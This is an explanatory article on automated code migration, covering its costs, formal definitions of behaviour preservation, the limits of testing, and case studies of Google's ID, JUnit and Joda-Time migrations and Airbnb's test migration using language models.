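# Automated code migration: moving software between languages and frameworks without changing what it does

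## What code migration is and why it costs so much

Code migration changes the language, framework, library, platform or data types of existing software without changing its behaviour. Users should notice no difference, except perhaps that the program runs faster or crashes less. Teams usually migrate for mundane reasons, such as a number field that will soon run out of values or the retirement of the few engineers who can read the old language. Most systems go through several migrations over their lifetime, as Ziftci, Kim and colleagues note in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025), their account of a migration that Google had earlier done by hand.

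### Four kinds of migration

A library or version upgrade is usually the least drastic kind of migration. The program keeps its language and structure but calls a newer release of a package, or a different package that does the same job. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from version 3 to version 4 of JUnit, a Java library for writing tests.

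Changing frameworks requires deeper changes to the code, because a framework determines how the code around it is organised. Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes how Airbnb moved nearly 3,500 test files from Enzyme to React Testing Library, both of which test web interfaces. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, tests for the two look so different because an Enzyme test operates on a single interface component, while React Testing Library works on the whole rendered page. Airbnb therefore could not have migrated its tests just by swapping function names.

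A data-type change alters how a program stores a value. Google's advertising business identified users, merchants and campaigns with 32-bit integers, which have a maximum of 2,147,483,647, and had to widen them to 64 bits before the numbers ran out.

Porting a program means rewriting it in another programming language. In 2026 GitHub ported the Copilot runtime, which runs sessions, tools and model calls for its coding assistant, from TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026).

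### The basic tools

Ziftci and colleagues explain the data-type change with an imaginary toy shop. The example also shows what a programmer's ordinary tools can and cannot catch. Each toy has a 32-bit integer ID, which the shop's engineers widen to 64 bits in the file that defines the data format. One line of the Java code still copies the ID into a 32-bit variable. The compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, rejects that line. Its type checker compares the type of each value with the type its destination accepts, and a 64-bit integer does not fit in a 32-bit variable.

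Another line reads the first bit of the ID by shifting the ID 31 places. After the change, it should shift 63 places, but the line still compiles because 31 is still a valid value.

Compilers work on a syntax tree, a nested structure in which functions contain statements and statements contain expressions. Migration tools can search and rewrite the same tree, so they can distinguish a function call from the same text in a comment. How much this helps depends on the language. Wright reports in *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter on Google's engineering practice, that automated changes are much easier in languages that check types before the program runs than in Python, Ruby or JavaScript.

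Engineers have to rely on tests to catch the stray 31. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the software and compare its results with expected ones. If every toy in the tests has a small ID, the suite may pass even if the code can't handle a large one, so Ziftci and colleagues advise changing the test data too, to values too large for a 32-bit integer. In continuous integration, a server builds the software and runs the suite on each proposed change to find regressions, which are things that worked before the change and fail after it. In code review, another engineer reads the change before it joins the shared code.

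Language models are the newest tool for code migration. They are trained on large amounts of text and code, and can edit a file based on an instruction in plain English. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing them, running the compiler and the tests, and acting on the results.

### Where the money goes

Google's engineers once did the 32-bit to 64-bit change by hand for a single kind of ID. It took them around two years.

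The engineers began by searching for references to the ID with text patterns, but a search for "toy_id" also matches an unrelated field called "toy_id_processed", and no search for the name can find the 31. They then edited each match, which led them to other places that passed the value along. They also had to edit the tests and find out why any of them failed. A single ID can require hundreds to thousands of changes. Wright gives Google's rule of thumb that beyond about 500 edits, an engineer is better off learning the company's change-generation tools than making the edits by hand.

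Changes also have to be reviewed, and automation can add to that work. Wright observes that writing a change used to take about as much effort as reading it, which limited how much work one engineer could create for others. Better tools removed that limit. When Google later automated much of its ID migration, three developers ran it, but their changes still went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams.

A team also can't submit a large migration all at once. The more files a change touches, the more likely it is that a colleague has edited one of them before the change is submitted. Test failures also become harder to trace: one that is easy to trace in a change of 25 files is very hard to trace in a change of 10,000. Google therefore splits large changes into pieces that engineers can submit independently, so the old and new forms have to work side by side until the last piece is in. Engineers then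 release the new version gradually and watch for harm. The two largest of Google's 39 automated ID migrations needed a staged release like this, which the automation did not help with.

Ports are also expensive because the company has to maintain two programs until the work is done. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how the schedule slips. A team estimates nine months, but by then the old program has gained features that the new one also needs. Adding them takes another six months, during which more features arrive. Eventually somebody imposes a feature freeze, and the nine months have become eighteen, or more than twenty-four. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, adds that a team could maintain two code bases for years, reach 90% parity, and have a bigger problem than when it started.

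The freeze also delays other work on the software. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that a rewrite by hand would have meant a year without bug fixes, security fixes or new features. He did not consider that a realistic option.

### Why line count is a poor guide

Published figures for the labour needed to migrate code by hand range from months to hundreds of years. The figure for part of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, a web browser, is at the low end and comes from the browser's developer, quoted in Willison (2026). Toub's estimate for the Copilot runtime, which Downie quotes in *Making the migration affordable* (2026), is somewhere in the middle.

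| Migration | Size | Cost by hand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of ID at Google, 32 to 64 bits | One field and all references to it | About two years (actual) | Ziftci and colleagues |
| IDs across Google Ads | Tens of thousands of places in thousands of files | Hundreds of engineer-years | Nikolov and colleagues |
| Airbnb's interface tests | Nearly 3,500 files | 1.5 years of engineering time | Covey-Brandt |
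| Part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine | About 25,000 lines of Rust | "Multiple months" for one developer | Willison |
| Bun, from Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig | Three engineers for about a year | The Pragmatic Engineer |
| Copilot runtime, from TypeScript to Rust | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | A whole team for a year or two | Downie |

Only the first figure is a record of work people did. The others are estimates, and developers made the last three after agents had done the job. Sumner works for Anthropic and Toub for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and both employers sell such agents. The figures are good enough to give orders of magnitude.

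The effort a migration takes does not line up with the size of the edit. The edit that defines Google's ID migration replaces one word in one line, but the work on everything that depended on that line took two years. In the later, automated migrations, one ID needed 4,594 characters of edits across 350 files, while another needed 16,406 characters in only 175. Two others required almost equal amounts of editing, but engineers submitted one as 39 separate changes and the other, which involved five programming languages, as 185.

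Some dependencies are easy to follow. If a function returns a new type, its callers have to accept it. A compiler can't detect other dependencies. Nikolov and colleagues found IDs that programs wrote out as text, far from the code that used them. Anthropic gives the example of a Python function that accepts any object with the right two methods. An engineer has to read the whole code base to learn which objects are passed to it. Nobody had written down what the function accepts, but TypeScript requires a declaration, so anyone porting the function has to work it out.

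Sometimes people and systems outside the program depend on how it behaves. Downie moved DasBlog, a blogging system of roughly 40,000 lines of C#, from Microsoft's old Web Forms framework to ASP.NET Core. Old web addresses still had to lead to the right pages, and users had to be able to log in with their existing passwords.

Knowledge of the old system also disappears. The problem is most acute with COBOL, a language that dates from around 1960 and still handles much of the world's banking. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) describes systems whose developers retired years ago and whose documentation has not kept up with decades of changes. It says that understanding the code is the most expensive step in replacing it. Modules in such systems may be connected only through a shared file or database. GitHub says in an article on legacy systems that organisations have no idea what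 their code does any more. Google's operations engineers use the term "haunted graveyard" for software so old or obscure that nobody dares touch it. Wright's remedy is thorough testing, which works for any system but is expensive to add late.

### Spolsky's warning and the reply of 2026

The best-known case against large rewrites is the programmer Joel Spolsky's essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000). Netscape, whose browser had once led the market, had thrown away its code and started again. It was about to release a public beta of version 6.0, almost three years after version 4.0, with no 5.0 in between. Spolsky called the decision to start again the worst strategic mistake a software company can make.

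Spolsky argues that programmers want to rewrite old programs because code is harder to read than to write, which makes old code look like a mess. They are probably wrong, because the odd-looking lines in an ugly two-page function are bug fixes. One handles a computer that has run low on memory, and another handles a user who removes a floppy disk halfway through an operation. Each bug took weeks of real use to find, even if the fix was only two characters long. A team that starts over discards these fixes, and since it is seldom the team that wrote the first version, it will repeat most of the old mistakes and add new ones. Meanwhile, the company spends years selling an old product that it cannot change, which gives its competitors a lead of two or three years. Spolsky recommended repairing the existing code in place, by moving badly placed code step by step and rewriting only the small part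 that is slow.

His evidence is a handful of failed rewrites, and he doesn't count the ones that went well. One of the failures does support his reasoning about time. Microsoft abandoned a rewrite of Word but lost only money, because it had kept working on the old version and still had something to ship.

Most of the industry followed that advice for 25 years. Sumner himself writes that "historically, rewrites are a terrible idea", and those defending rewrites in 2026 mostly accept the history but dispute that rewrites still cost too much. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) answers Spolsky by name, arguing that many of the profession's habits were responses to the cost of writing code, which has collapsed. Rewrites suit agents particularly well because the existing program acts as the specification. Anthropic estimates that a million-line migration used to cost $3 million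 to $4 million over four years and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, with Bun at about $165,000. When migration is this cheap and a team can delete a failed attempt and try again, a year of patches for memory bugs is reason enough to migrate.

GitHub's port is the case most relevant to Spolsky's fear of a product standing still. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and went in piece by piece, through 128 pull requests (changes that engineers propose for review), while releases continued. Model usage cost around $120,000, and Toub estimates that he spent three weeks of his own time on the port. These figures leave out some of the labour. GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points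 out that teammates built the connections to other languages and reviewed the code.

Spolsky's point about lost bug fixes is harder to answer. It applies fully to a new design, but Sumner chose a mechanical port that kept Bun's architecture and tests, so the two-character fix should carry over with the line that contains it. That depends on the translation being faithful and on somebody noticing when it is not. Engineer's Codex concedes that "the old system's hidden behavior is exactly what agents miss", and *The Rewrite Is Cheap Now. Being Right Isn't* (tianpan.co, 2026) makes the same objection in its title. The essay also reports that the average programme in mainframe modernisation, where lost knowledge matters most, cost $9.1 million in 2024 and $7.2 million in 2025. These figures predate the agents of 2026, but a fall of about a fifth is small compared with what Anthropic and GitHub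 report for their ports.

IBM objected that moving code does not replicate decades of integration between hardware and software, as ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline cost prohibitive COBOL modernization* reports. IBM has an obvious interest in saying so, since it sells mainframes and its shares fell 13.2% after Anthropic's COBOL announcement. The Pragmatic Engineer, which does not sell mainframes, also attaches conditions to the Bun result: a motivated engineer who knows the code base very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on model usage without knowing how well it will work. A forty-year-old COBOL system may have a generous budget but lack such an engineer and test suite.

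## What it means to preserve a program's behaviour

A port can replace every line of a program and still preserve its behaviour, so a definition of preservation has to ignore the code and look at what the program does. Call the old program P and the new one Q. Let D be the set of inputs that matter, and E the set of environments the program has to run in, meaning the operating system, files, clock, network and settings around it. Obs stands for whatever an outsider can observe when a program runs. Q preserves the semantics, or meaning, of P if:

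for every x in D and every e in E, Obs(P, x, e) = Obs(Q, x, e)

The formula means nothing until someone chooses D, E and Obs, and two engineers who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same port. The choice is occasionally easy, though few migrations are as simple as the case in *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026). That paper deals with small pieces of Rust code that have no side effects and that the compiler has already checked, so it can ignore everything except the values they return.

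### Inputs, environment and observations

*Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why the inputs matter. A C++ function accepts an ID only if the whole string consists of two capital letters and four digits. A language model translated it into Java using a method that looks for the pattern anywhere in the string. Both versions accept "AB1234", but the Java version also accepts "xxAB1234yy". The two functions are equivalent if D contains only well-formed IDs, but not if it contains anything a user might type, because the Java version then accepts some of the bad IDs that the function was meant to reject.

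A narrow D is legitimate as long as the team states it. *Heimdall* (2026) covers migrating eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel, from C to Rust. It requires the two versions to agree only on inputs for which every call to the kernel's helper functions succeeds. In the paper, "verified" means equivalent on those inputs.

The test environment can affect whether a translation passes, even when the code stays the same. Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, inspected 150 of the roughly 600 GPT-4o translations that had failed a set of benchmarks and found that some were correct. In some cases the compile command had left out the mathematics library, and in others a Python program had missed a time limit meant for fast C++ code. An incorrect translation can also pass. One that dropped Spolsky's old bug fixes, for a computer low on memory and a floppy disk removed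 too early, could pass on a test machine with plenty of memory and no floppy drive.

*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) lists the observations that MIT Lincoln Laboratory compares when it tests ports for the US defence research agency DARPA. Each test fixes the program's input, command-line arguments and environment variables. The laboratory then compares the normal output, error output and return code, along with any files the program created, changed or deleted. For a library, it compares the state that callers can see. The laboratory expects to extend the list as it adds features such as networking.

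Leaving a behaviour off the list of what to preserve means treating it as something nobody cares about. A comparison that checks only successful results will not detect that the new program crashes on a bad request where the old one returned a helpful error. If the comparison sorts records before checking them, it will miss a change in their order.

Timing and memory use are more awkward because teams often migrate to change them. It therefore makes sense to set a limit instead of requiring exact equality. For example, the new program might have to answer within 200 milliseconds or fit on the existing machines. Rabbi and colleagues found C translations that tried to reserve more than 16 gigabytes of memory for arrays, a pattern the model had carried over from the source program. Whether such a translation is correct depends on how much memory the machine has.

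### Refinement and undefined behaviour

Compilers also have to preserve the meaning of the programs they translate, and the theory of migration borrows from compiler theory. The standard account is Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, which describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves behaviour. Leroy defines a program's behaviour as its inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array.

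Leroy considers the requirement that a source program and its compiled version have exactly the same behaviours "too strong to be usable". C lets a compiler choose the order in which parts of an expression are evaluated, so the source program may have several behaviours and the compiled program only one. A compiler may also delete a division whose result the program never uses. If that division was by zero, the source program could crash where the compiled program continues.

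The weaker requirement, refinement, is that everything Q can do is something P could have done. In symbols, Beh(Q) ⊆ Beh(P), where Beh is the set of a program's possible behaviours. Leroy requires this only when P never goes wrong. If the old program could return customers in any order, a new one that always sorts them by name refines it. The old program does not refine the new one, because it can return customers in other orders.

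The hardest case is undefined behaviour, for which the C standard sets no requirements. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, assume that a C program can do anything once it reaches undefined behaviour, so whatever the Rust program does from then on counts as a refinement. By contrast, if the compiled C program reliably prints a particular number because of undefined behaviour, Okhravi and colleagues expect the Rust program to print the same number. A Rust port that stops with an error message instead would be correct by the first standard and wrong by the second. In practice, Okhravi and colleagues leave known cases of undefined behaviour out of their automatic scoring and assess them separately.

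In an example from *Heimdall*, a C program leaves some bytes of a buffer unfilled, while its Rust translation fills them with zeros. The checker finds the programs equivalent if unfilled memory is assumed always to read as zero, but it finds a counterexample if those bytes can hold any value. The translation would count as a refinement either way, because zero is one of the values the old program could have produced.

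### Why no tool can decide every case

Even with D, E and Obs settled, no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. This follows from Henry Gordon Rice's proof, in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, that every non-trivial question about what programs do is undecidable.

No tool can always decide whether two programs are equivalent. Suppose a program P prints 0 and stops. For any program M, we can build a program Q that runs M, discards its output, and then prints 0 and stops. Q is equivalent to P exactly when M finishes. A tool that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

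The theorem means that any reliable tool must sometimes fail to reach an answer, though it can still settle particular cases. Leroy's rule is that a checker should reject a translation when it cannot establish equivalence. Kim and colleagues proved 486 of 519 translations correct and found three to be wrong, which leaves 30 with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Trying every input is practical only for very small programs. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. Most teams therefore rely on tests.

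### What passing tests show

A passing test shows that the new program gave the expected result on one input in one environment, but authors often claim more. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) reports "complete end-to-end semantic equivalence" for eight C projects that a model translated into Rust, because all eight pass their original end-to-end tests. It also notes that the remaining compiler warnings are mainly in code that those tests barely exercise. Okhravi and colleagues are more careful and state that they have not proved equivalence, since a test suite can check only what it covers.

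Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often test suites miss changes in behaviour. They had six models restructure existing code, then ran the old and new versions on thousands of generated inputs. Depending on the model and task, 19–35% of the new versions behaved differently, and the existing tests missed about 21% of those. At that rate, about 4–7% of all rewrites changed the code's behaviour but still passed the tests. The models included GPT-4o and CodeLlama, which are now old. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes, but using them does not make the existing tests more thorough.

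Tests support a stronger claim if their inputs are a random sample of real use. Suppose the new program fails on an unknown fraction q of real requests, and a team tests it on 1,000 real requests drawn at random and sees no failures. The probability of that result is (1 − q)^1000, which is about 1 in 23,000 if q is 1% and about 5% if q is 0.3%. The team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In general, N passes and no failures give a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

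A service with a million requests a day could give 3,000 wrong answers daily and still be within this bound. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million passes.

Nuclear engineers use the same reasoning. Engineers tested the computer that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, in England, on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of no more than 0.1%. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that 4,603 runs without a failure are enough for 99% confidence in that figure.

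Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the assumptions behind such claims. The tests must follow the same distribution as real use, the runs must be independent, and the oracle, which decides whether an output is right, must detect every failure. A reactor's oracle is simple, because every simulated emergency should shut the reactor down. A migration can use the old program as its oracle, but this detects differences only in the behaviour someone chose to compare.

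The first assumption is the most likely to fail in a migration. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on its probability of failure. Only six of the tests cover a rare class of input. If that class grows from 0.2% of real use to 10.2%, the bound rises to about 4%. Adding 300 tests of the rare class would lower it to about 0.2%.

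If a class of inputs has no tests, every input in it could fail. This happens when a company widens its IDs to 64 bits but its test suite contains only small IDs. A thousand handwritten tests are useful for finding bugs, but they are not a random sample, so the rule of three gives no bound on the failure rate.

Repeated repairs weaken the claim too. Littlewood and Wright point out that even a bad program will eventually pass a random test if it gets enough attempts. By their calculation, a program that fails on its 1,000th run should have to complete 5,635 runs without failure after the fix, instead of the original 4,602 (their Bayesian figure is one lower than the classical one). This matters for agents, which typically edit a program until its tests pass. Agents also tend to reuse the same tests in every round. Once an agent has adjusted the code to fit those tests, passing them is much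 weaker evidence about other inputs, even if the tests were originally chosen at random.

### From equivalent parts to an equivalent whole

Large migrations usually proceed one component at a time, and teams test each component separately, which is enough under certain conditions. Leroy notes that if P agrees with an intermediate version and that version agrees with Q, then P agrees with Q. A team can therefore replace 50 components in 50 steps, provided no step changes what the whole system does.

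A replacement is safe in this sense if the new component agrees with the old one on every input its neighbours can send and in every environment they can create. It must also agree on everything the neighbours rely on. These requirements form the contract at the component boundary, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

Testing components separately can easily miss part of the contract between them. Google's book on software engineering gives the example of a library that stores values in a hash table, which does not guarantee their order, and sends them to another program. That program comes to depend on the order in which the values arrive. Suppose a team replaces the library and compares the old and new responses as unordered sets. The new library passes, and the receiving program passes its own tests, but the system breaks when the two run together because the order has changed.

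Small risks at each boundary add up. Suppose a system has 200 boundaries, and a migration preserves each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that it preserves all of them is 0.99^200, or about 0.13. For a 90% chance of preserving all 200, each boundary would need a probability of about 0.9995.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If each boundary has a 0.99 chance of surviving, two of the 200 break on average whether or not the failures are independent, but the chance that all 200 survive depends on whether the breaks are spread out or bunched together. That chance is 0.99 if a single misunderstanding, such as the wrong treatment of missing values, either breaks every boundary or breaks none, and zero if exactly two boundaries break every time.

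Bunching is plausible when one model translates every component with the same instructions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) point out in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that even separately written programs tend to fail on similar inputs. They therefore assume the worst case instead of independence. For a system that fails whenever any component does, their bound depends entirely on the component with the fewest tests. If 199 components each pass 10,000 random tests and one passes only 100, the 95% bound for the whole system is about 3%. Their method also assumes that the system works whenever all its components do, which is not true in the hash-table example.

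### Hyrum's law and old bugs

Dependencies like the one on hash order are common. Hyrum's law, named after Hyrum Wright of Google, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, regardless of what its developers promise in the documentation.

Java's documentation warns programmers not to rely on the order of a hash table. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021) describes how a new version of Java changed that order and exposed tests that had worked only because a particular test always ran first and set up the others. Google engineers introduced a fast hash function with a comment saying that its algorithm could change. Kennelly (2025) reports in *Performance Tip of the Week #93* that production systems still came to rely on its values as permanent labels for stored data. Google also mentions code that uses the unpredictable order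 of a hash table to generate random numbers, so making the order predictable would break that code.

Taken literally, the law means that a migration is safe only if it reproduces everything, including mistakes, which programmers call bug-for-bug compatibility. When the order of JUnit's tests changed with Java 7, the library's developers partly followed this approach by making the old order official. Python and Go instead shuffle ordering deliberately so that nobody can come to depend on it. Google now does this in its own hash tables, which makes them slower to copy, and Kennelly recommends it only for details that are likely to change. Shuffling helps with the next migration, but introducing it during the current one would add another change in behaviour.

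Opinions differ most over whether to preserve bugs. Callers may have adapted to them, and a team comparing old and new outputs can't easily distinguish a deliberate fix from a translation error. But teams often port C programs to Rust precisely to get rid of memory bugs. The unfilled buffer in *Heimdall* leaks information about where the Linux kernel sits in memory, which is useful to an attacker, and a faithful port would leak it too. For undefined behaviour, Okhravi and colleagues consider a silent change the worst outcome and preserving the bug a better one. Stopping with an error is another option, and they say the best choice is unclear.

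*Heimdall* suggests a sensible way to handle many of these cases. One of its C programs has a bug that affects inputs on which the C and Rust versions should agree, so the checker reports a mismatch. To claim equivalence, an engineer must first fix the C program and then compare it with the Rust version. The bug fix becomes a separate change, which colleagues can review and callers can object to, and the port only has to match the corrected program. The drawback is that somebody has to edit the old system, which everyone may be afraid to change.

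## How library, framework and type changes are automated

Because library, framework and type changes keep a program in its own language, much of the code can stay as it is and the existing tests often still run. Engineers automated many such changes long before language models could write code. Google and Airbnb have since used models for edits that the older tools could not make. Both companies still rely on ordinary programs to select the files the model edits and to check the result.

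### Codemods and fixed rules

A codemod is a script that rewrites code by fixed rules, usually on its syntax tree. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an upgrade small enough to show how a codemod works. The JavaScript project js-wacz uses a package called glob to list files. A bot raised the package's version from 8 to 10, but the code still called `glob.sync`. Version 10 offers a separate function, `globSync`, for the same job, so two lines of the program had to change.

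Before:

```js
import glob from 'glob'
for (const file of glob.sync(path)) { ... }
```

After:

```js
import { globSync } from 'glob'
for (const file of globSync(path)) { ... }
```

A developer made this edit by hand, but a codemod could make it in thousands of files. It would parse each file into a syntax tree, find the import from the glob package and record the name the file uses for it, since another file might use `g`. It would then find every call to `sync` on that name and replace it with a call to the new function, keeping the same arguments. Finally, it would update the import and write the tree back out as text. It would not change an unrelated variable named `glob`.

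The codemod would also miss any form of the code its author had not thought of. Suppose a programmer wrote `const list = glob.sync` and called `list(path)` further down. The rule matches calls to `glob.sync` and would find none, but it would still change the import, which would break the file.

OpenRewrite is a widely used tool of this kind for Java. Its rules, called recipes, work on a syntax tree that also stores types and spacing, so a recipe can distinguish two methods with the same name and preserve the file's layout. Large recipes combine many small ones. The recipe for moving to Java 21, for example, updates compiler settings and replaces outdated calls. Google's ClangMR does similar work for C++, using the Clang compiler to parse the code and many machines to process it in parallel. Before running such a tool, Google's engineers use Kythe to find the code they need to change. Kythe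 is an index that links each name in the code base to the places that define and use it.

Nikolov and Taneja (2024) report in *Accelerating code migrations with AI* that these tools work well for uniform changes with few edge cases. They work less well when an interface and the code that uses it in other components must change together, or when tests need updating. In those cases the right edit depends on how the surrounding code uses a value, so somebody would have to write a rule for each possibility.

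In *FreshBrew*, May, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested OpenRewrite on its own with 228 Java projects that build on Java 8 but not on Java 17. OpenRewrite could not construct its tree for 69 of them. After it processed the rest, 54.4% of the 228 projects compiled on Java 17, but only 7.0% passed their tests. As May and colleagues acknowledge, the evaluation is somewhat unfair, because OpenRewrite is meant to save developers time, not to finish upgrades unaided. If a project depends on a library that does not work on the new Java and has no direct replacement, OpenRewrite makes the edits it has rules for and leaves that problem to a developer.

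### Google's ID migration

Google's system for widening IDs from 32 to 64 bits uses fixed tools to search and check the code, and a language model to edit it. It runs every night until nothing is left to change.

An engineer first names the ID field. Kythe finds every place that refers to the field, then every place that refers to those places, and so on up to a distance of five. Ziftci and colleagues found that searching further adds many places, few of them relevant. This limit means the search can miss a distant component, which might keep cutting large IDs to 32 bits. A full analysis of how values flow through the program would be more precise, but they judged it too resource-intensive for code that thousands of developers had written in different styles.

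The system then sorts the places into four groups:

- **Not migrated:** the place certainly needs changing. An example is a test that sets an ID to −5, which fits in 32 bits.
- **Irrelevant:** the place certainly does not need changing, such as a line that only begins a class definition.
- **Relevant:** the code uses the ID, but no rule settles whether it needs to change.
- **Left over:** a developer has to look at the place and record a decision, which the system applies the following night.

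Files from the first and third groups go to a version of Gemini, Google's language model, that was trained further on Google's code but not on this task. The model receives the whole file, with the suspect lines marked, and a short instruction in English. For Java, the instruction is to change the ID to a `long` (a 64-bit integer) and to use IDs above ten billion in the tests, keeping negative IDs negative.

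The model may also edit lines that nobody marked, which makes up for the imprecise search. For instance, in the toy shop's tests, Kythe finds the line that gives a toy its ID, but the number comes from two lines above. In another case, the model changed an ID in a test and also in the text of the database query that the test expected. A type checker would not have connected the two. However, the instruction doesn't cover bit shifts. Kythe finds the line with the stray 31 because that line reads the ID, but the model or a reviewer still has to notice that the number is wrong.

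The system makes three attempts at each file and runs up to six checks on the results, starting with the cheapest:

1. The model returned an answer.
2. The edit changes more than spacing.
3. The new file parses, and its syntax tree differs from the old one.
4. The model, when asked again, says that the change was necessary.
5. The code builds.
6. The tests pass.

If more than one attempt passes, the system picks one at random. If none passes, a developer edits the file by hand. Developers inspect all the edits, correct them where necessary and send them to the code's owners for approval. The owners release the riskiest changes gradually.

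Over twelve months, three developers migrated 39 IDs this way, in 595 code changes.

| Who wrote the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 214 | 35.97% |
| Model, then a developer | 229 | 38.48% |
| Developer alone | 152 | 25.55% |

The model wrote at least the first version of 74.45% of the changes, but developers altered more than half of those before submitting them. Ziftci and colleagues also counted the characters inserted, deleted or replaced. The model made 64,996 of these 93,574 edits (69.46%), although edit counts are only a rough measure of effort.

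The developers estimated that the system halved the total time compared with earlier manual migrations. The estimate is plausible, since it includes searching and reviewing as well as editing, but nobody recorded the hours or used a comparison group, and the same developers had helped shape the system through their feedback.

People wrote the remaining 30.54% of the edits for several reasons. Some files were too long for the model to process at once, a limit that later versions of Gemini have eased. The model was weak in Dart, a programming language scarce in its training data. Sometimes it only reformatted the code, added pointless comments or made unrelated changes. Some tests compare results with stored output files, and the system could not run the special tools needed to update those files. Other tests were already failing before the migration, so the system rejected good edits until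 the owners fixed those tests. The developers also did more by hand while they were learning to use the system. Nikolov and colleagues add that engineers usually had to undo at least some of the model's edits because those edits were wrong or unnecessary.

### JUnit, Joda-Time and whether models should plan

Google used the same toolkit to move old tests from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4. The engineers already had a list of the files, and each conversion would have been fairly simple for a person, but there were too many edge cases for fixed rules. In one file, the old test called a function inside a block meant to catch an error, and reported a failure if no error occurred. The model replaced the block with a single JUnit 4 call that checks that the error occurs.

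Google migrated 5,359 files in three months, modifying more than 149,000 lines, using a model whose prompt mostly listed the steps people follow when they do the conversion by hand. About 87% of the code the model generated went into the codebase unchanged. The engineers limited the number of changes each week because colleagues could not review them as fast as the model produced them.

A passing test suite doesn't prove that a model migrated every test from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 correctly. JUnit 3 identifies tests by name, while JUnit 4 requires the marker `@Test` above each one. If the model leaves out a marker, that test no longer runs, and the others still pass. Counting the tests that run before and after the migration would show whether any were lost.

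Replacing Joda-Time, an older Java library for dates and times, with Java's standard java.time package has been harder for Google. Many of the edits are simple substitutions, but Joda-Time's types also appear in interfaces between components. Changing one of these interfaces can require edits to hundreds of files, too many to submit at once.

Nikolov and colleagues used Kythe to group files that depend on each other's use of Joda-Time, and gave the model one group at a time to keep its edits consistent. Where a group interacted with code that was not ready to change, the model inserted functions that convert between the old and new types, which let that code keep using Joda-Time.

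Joda-Time's `Interval` type has no counterpart in java.time, so Google replaced it with a general-purpose range between two moments. An `Interval` includes its start but not its end. If the new range included both, an event at exactly the end would count as inside it. The code would still compile, and only a test at that exact moment would detect the difference, so Google warned the model about this case in the prompt.

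Google's technical leads estimated that the toolkit cut the time needed to migrate small groups of files by about 89%. Large groups still needed careful ordering and coordination with reviewers, and the migration was unfinished when Nikolov and colleagues wrote their account. The search also missed some connections made through Guice, a library that links components while the program runs.

In all these migrations, engineers fixed the order of the steps in advance: find the code, edit it, build it, test it and repair any failures. Nikolov and colleagues found that having the model plan the work was often unnecessary and complicated the system. Small prompts were easier to debug, and steps that did not use a model were cheaper and more predictable. A parser could compare the syntax trees before and after an edit to catch simple mistakes, such as a change to a method that should have stayed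 the same. The models of 2026 plan much better than the one Google used, but a fixed order is still cheaper and more predictable when the steps are known in advance.

### Airbnb's test migration

Airbnb also used a fixed sequence of steps to move its tests from Enzyme to React Testing Library. A model first rewrote each file. The pipeline then ran the new test, checked the file for style and type errors, and marked it as complete if it passed. If a check failed, it gave the model the error messages and the latest version of the file and tried again, up to a set limit. Most of the simple and moderately complex files passed within ten attempts. Because each file went through the stages separately, Airbnb could process hundreds at once.

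More context helped with the difficult files, which more attempts had not solved. By the end, a prompt could contain up to 50 related files, including the component under test, other tests from the same directory and example conversions that engineers had written by hand. According to Covey-Brandt, choosing the right files mattered more than the wording of the instructions.

The first full run completed 75% of the files in four hours and left nearly 900 unfinished. The pipeline had added a comment to each file recording which steps had passed, so engineers could see where files got stuck. They took five to ten files with the same problem, adjusted the prompts and scripts until those files passed, then reran the pipeline on all the remaining files. After four days of repeating this, 97% of the files were complete.

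Just under 100 files remained, many after 50 to 100 attempts. Engineers finished these by hand in another week, starting from the model's failed versions. The four-hour figure therefore excludes most of the work. The whole project took six weeks, but Airbnb had expected it to take a year and a half.

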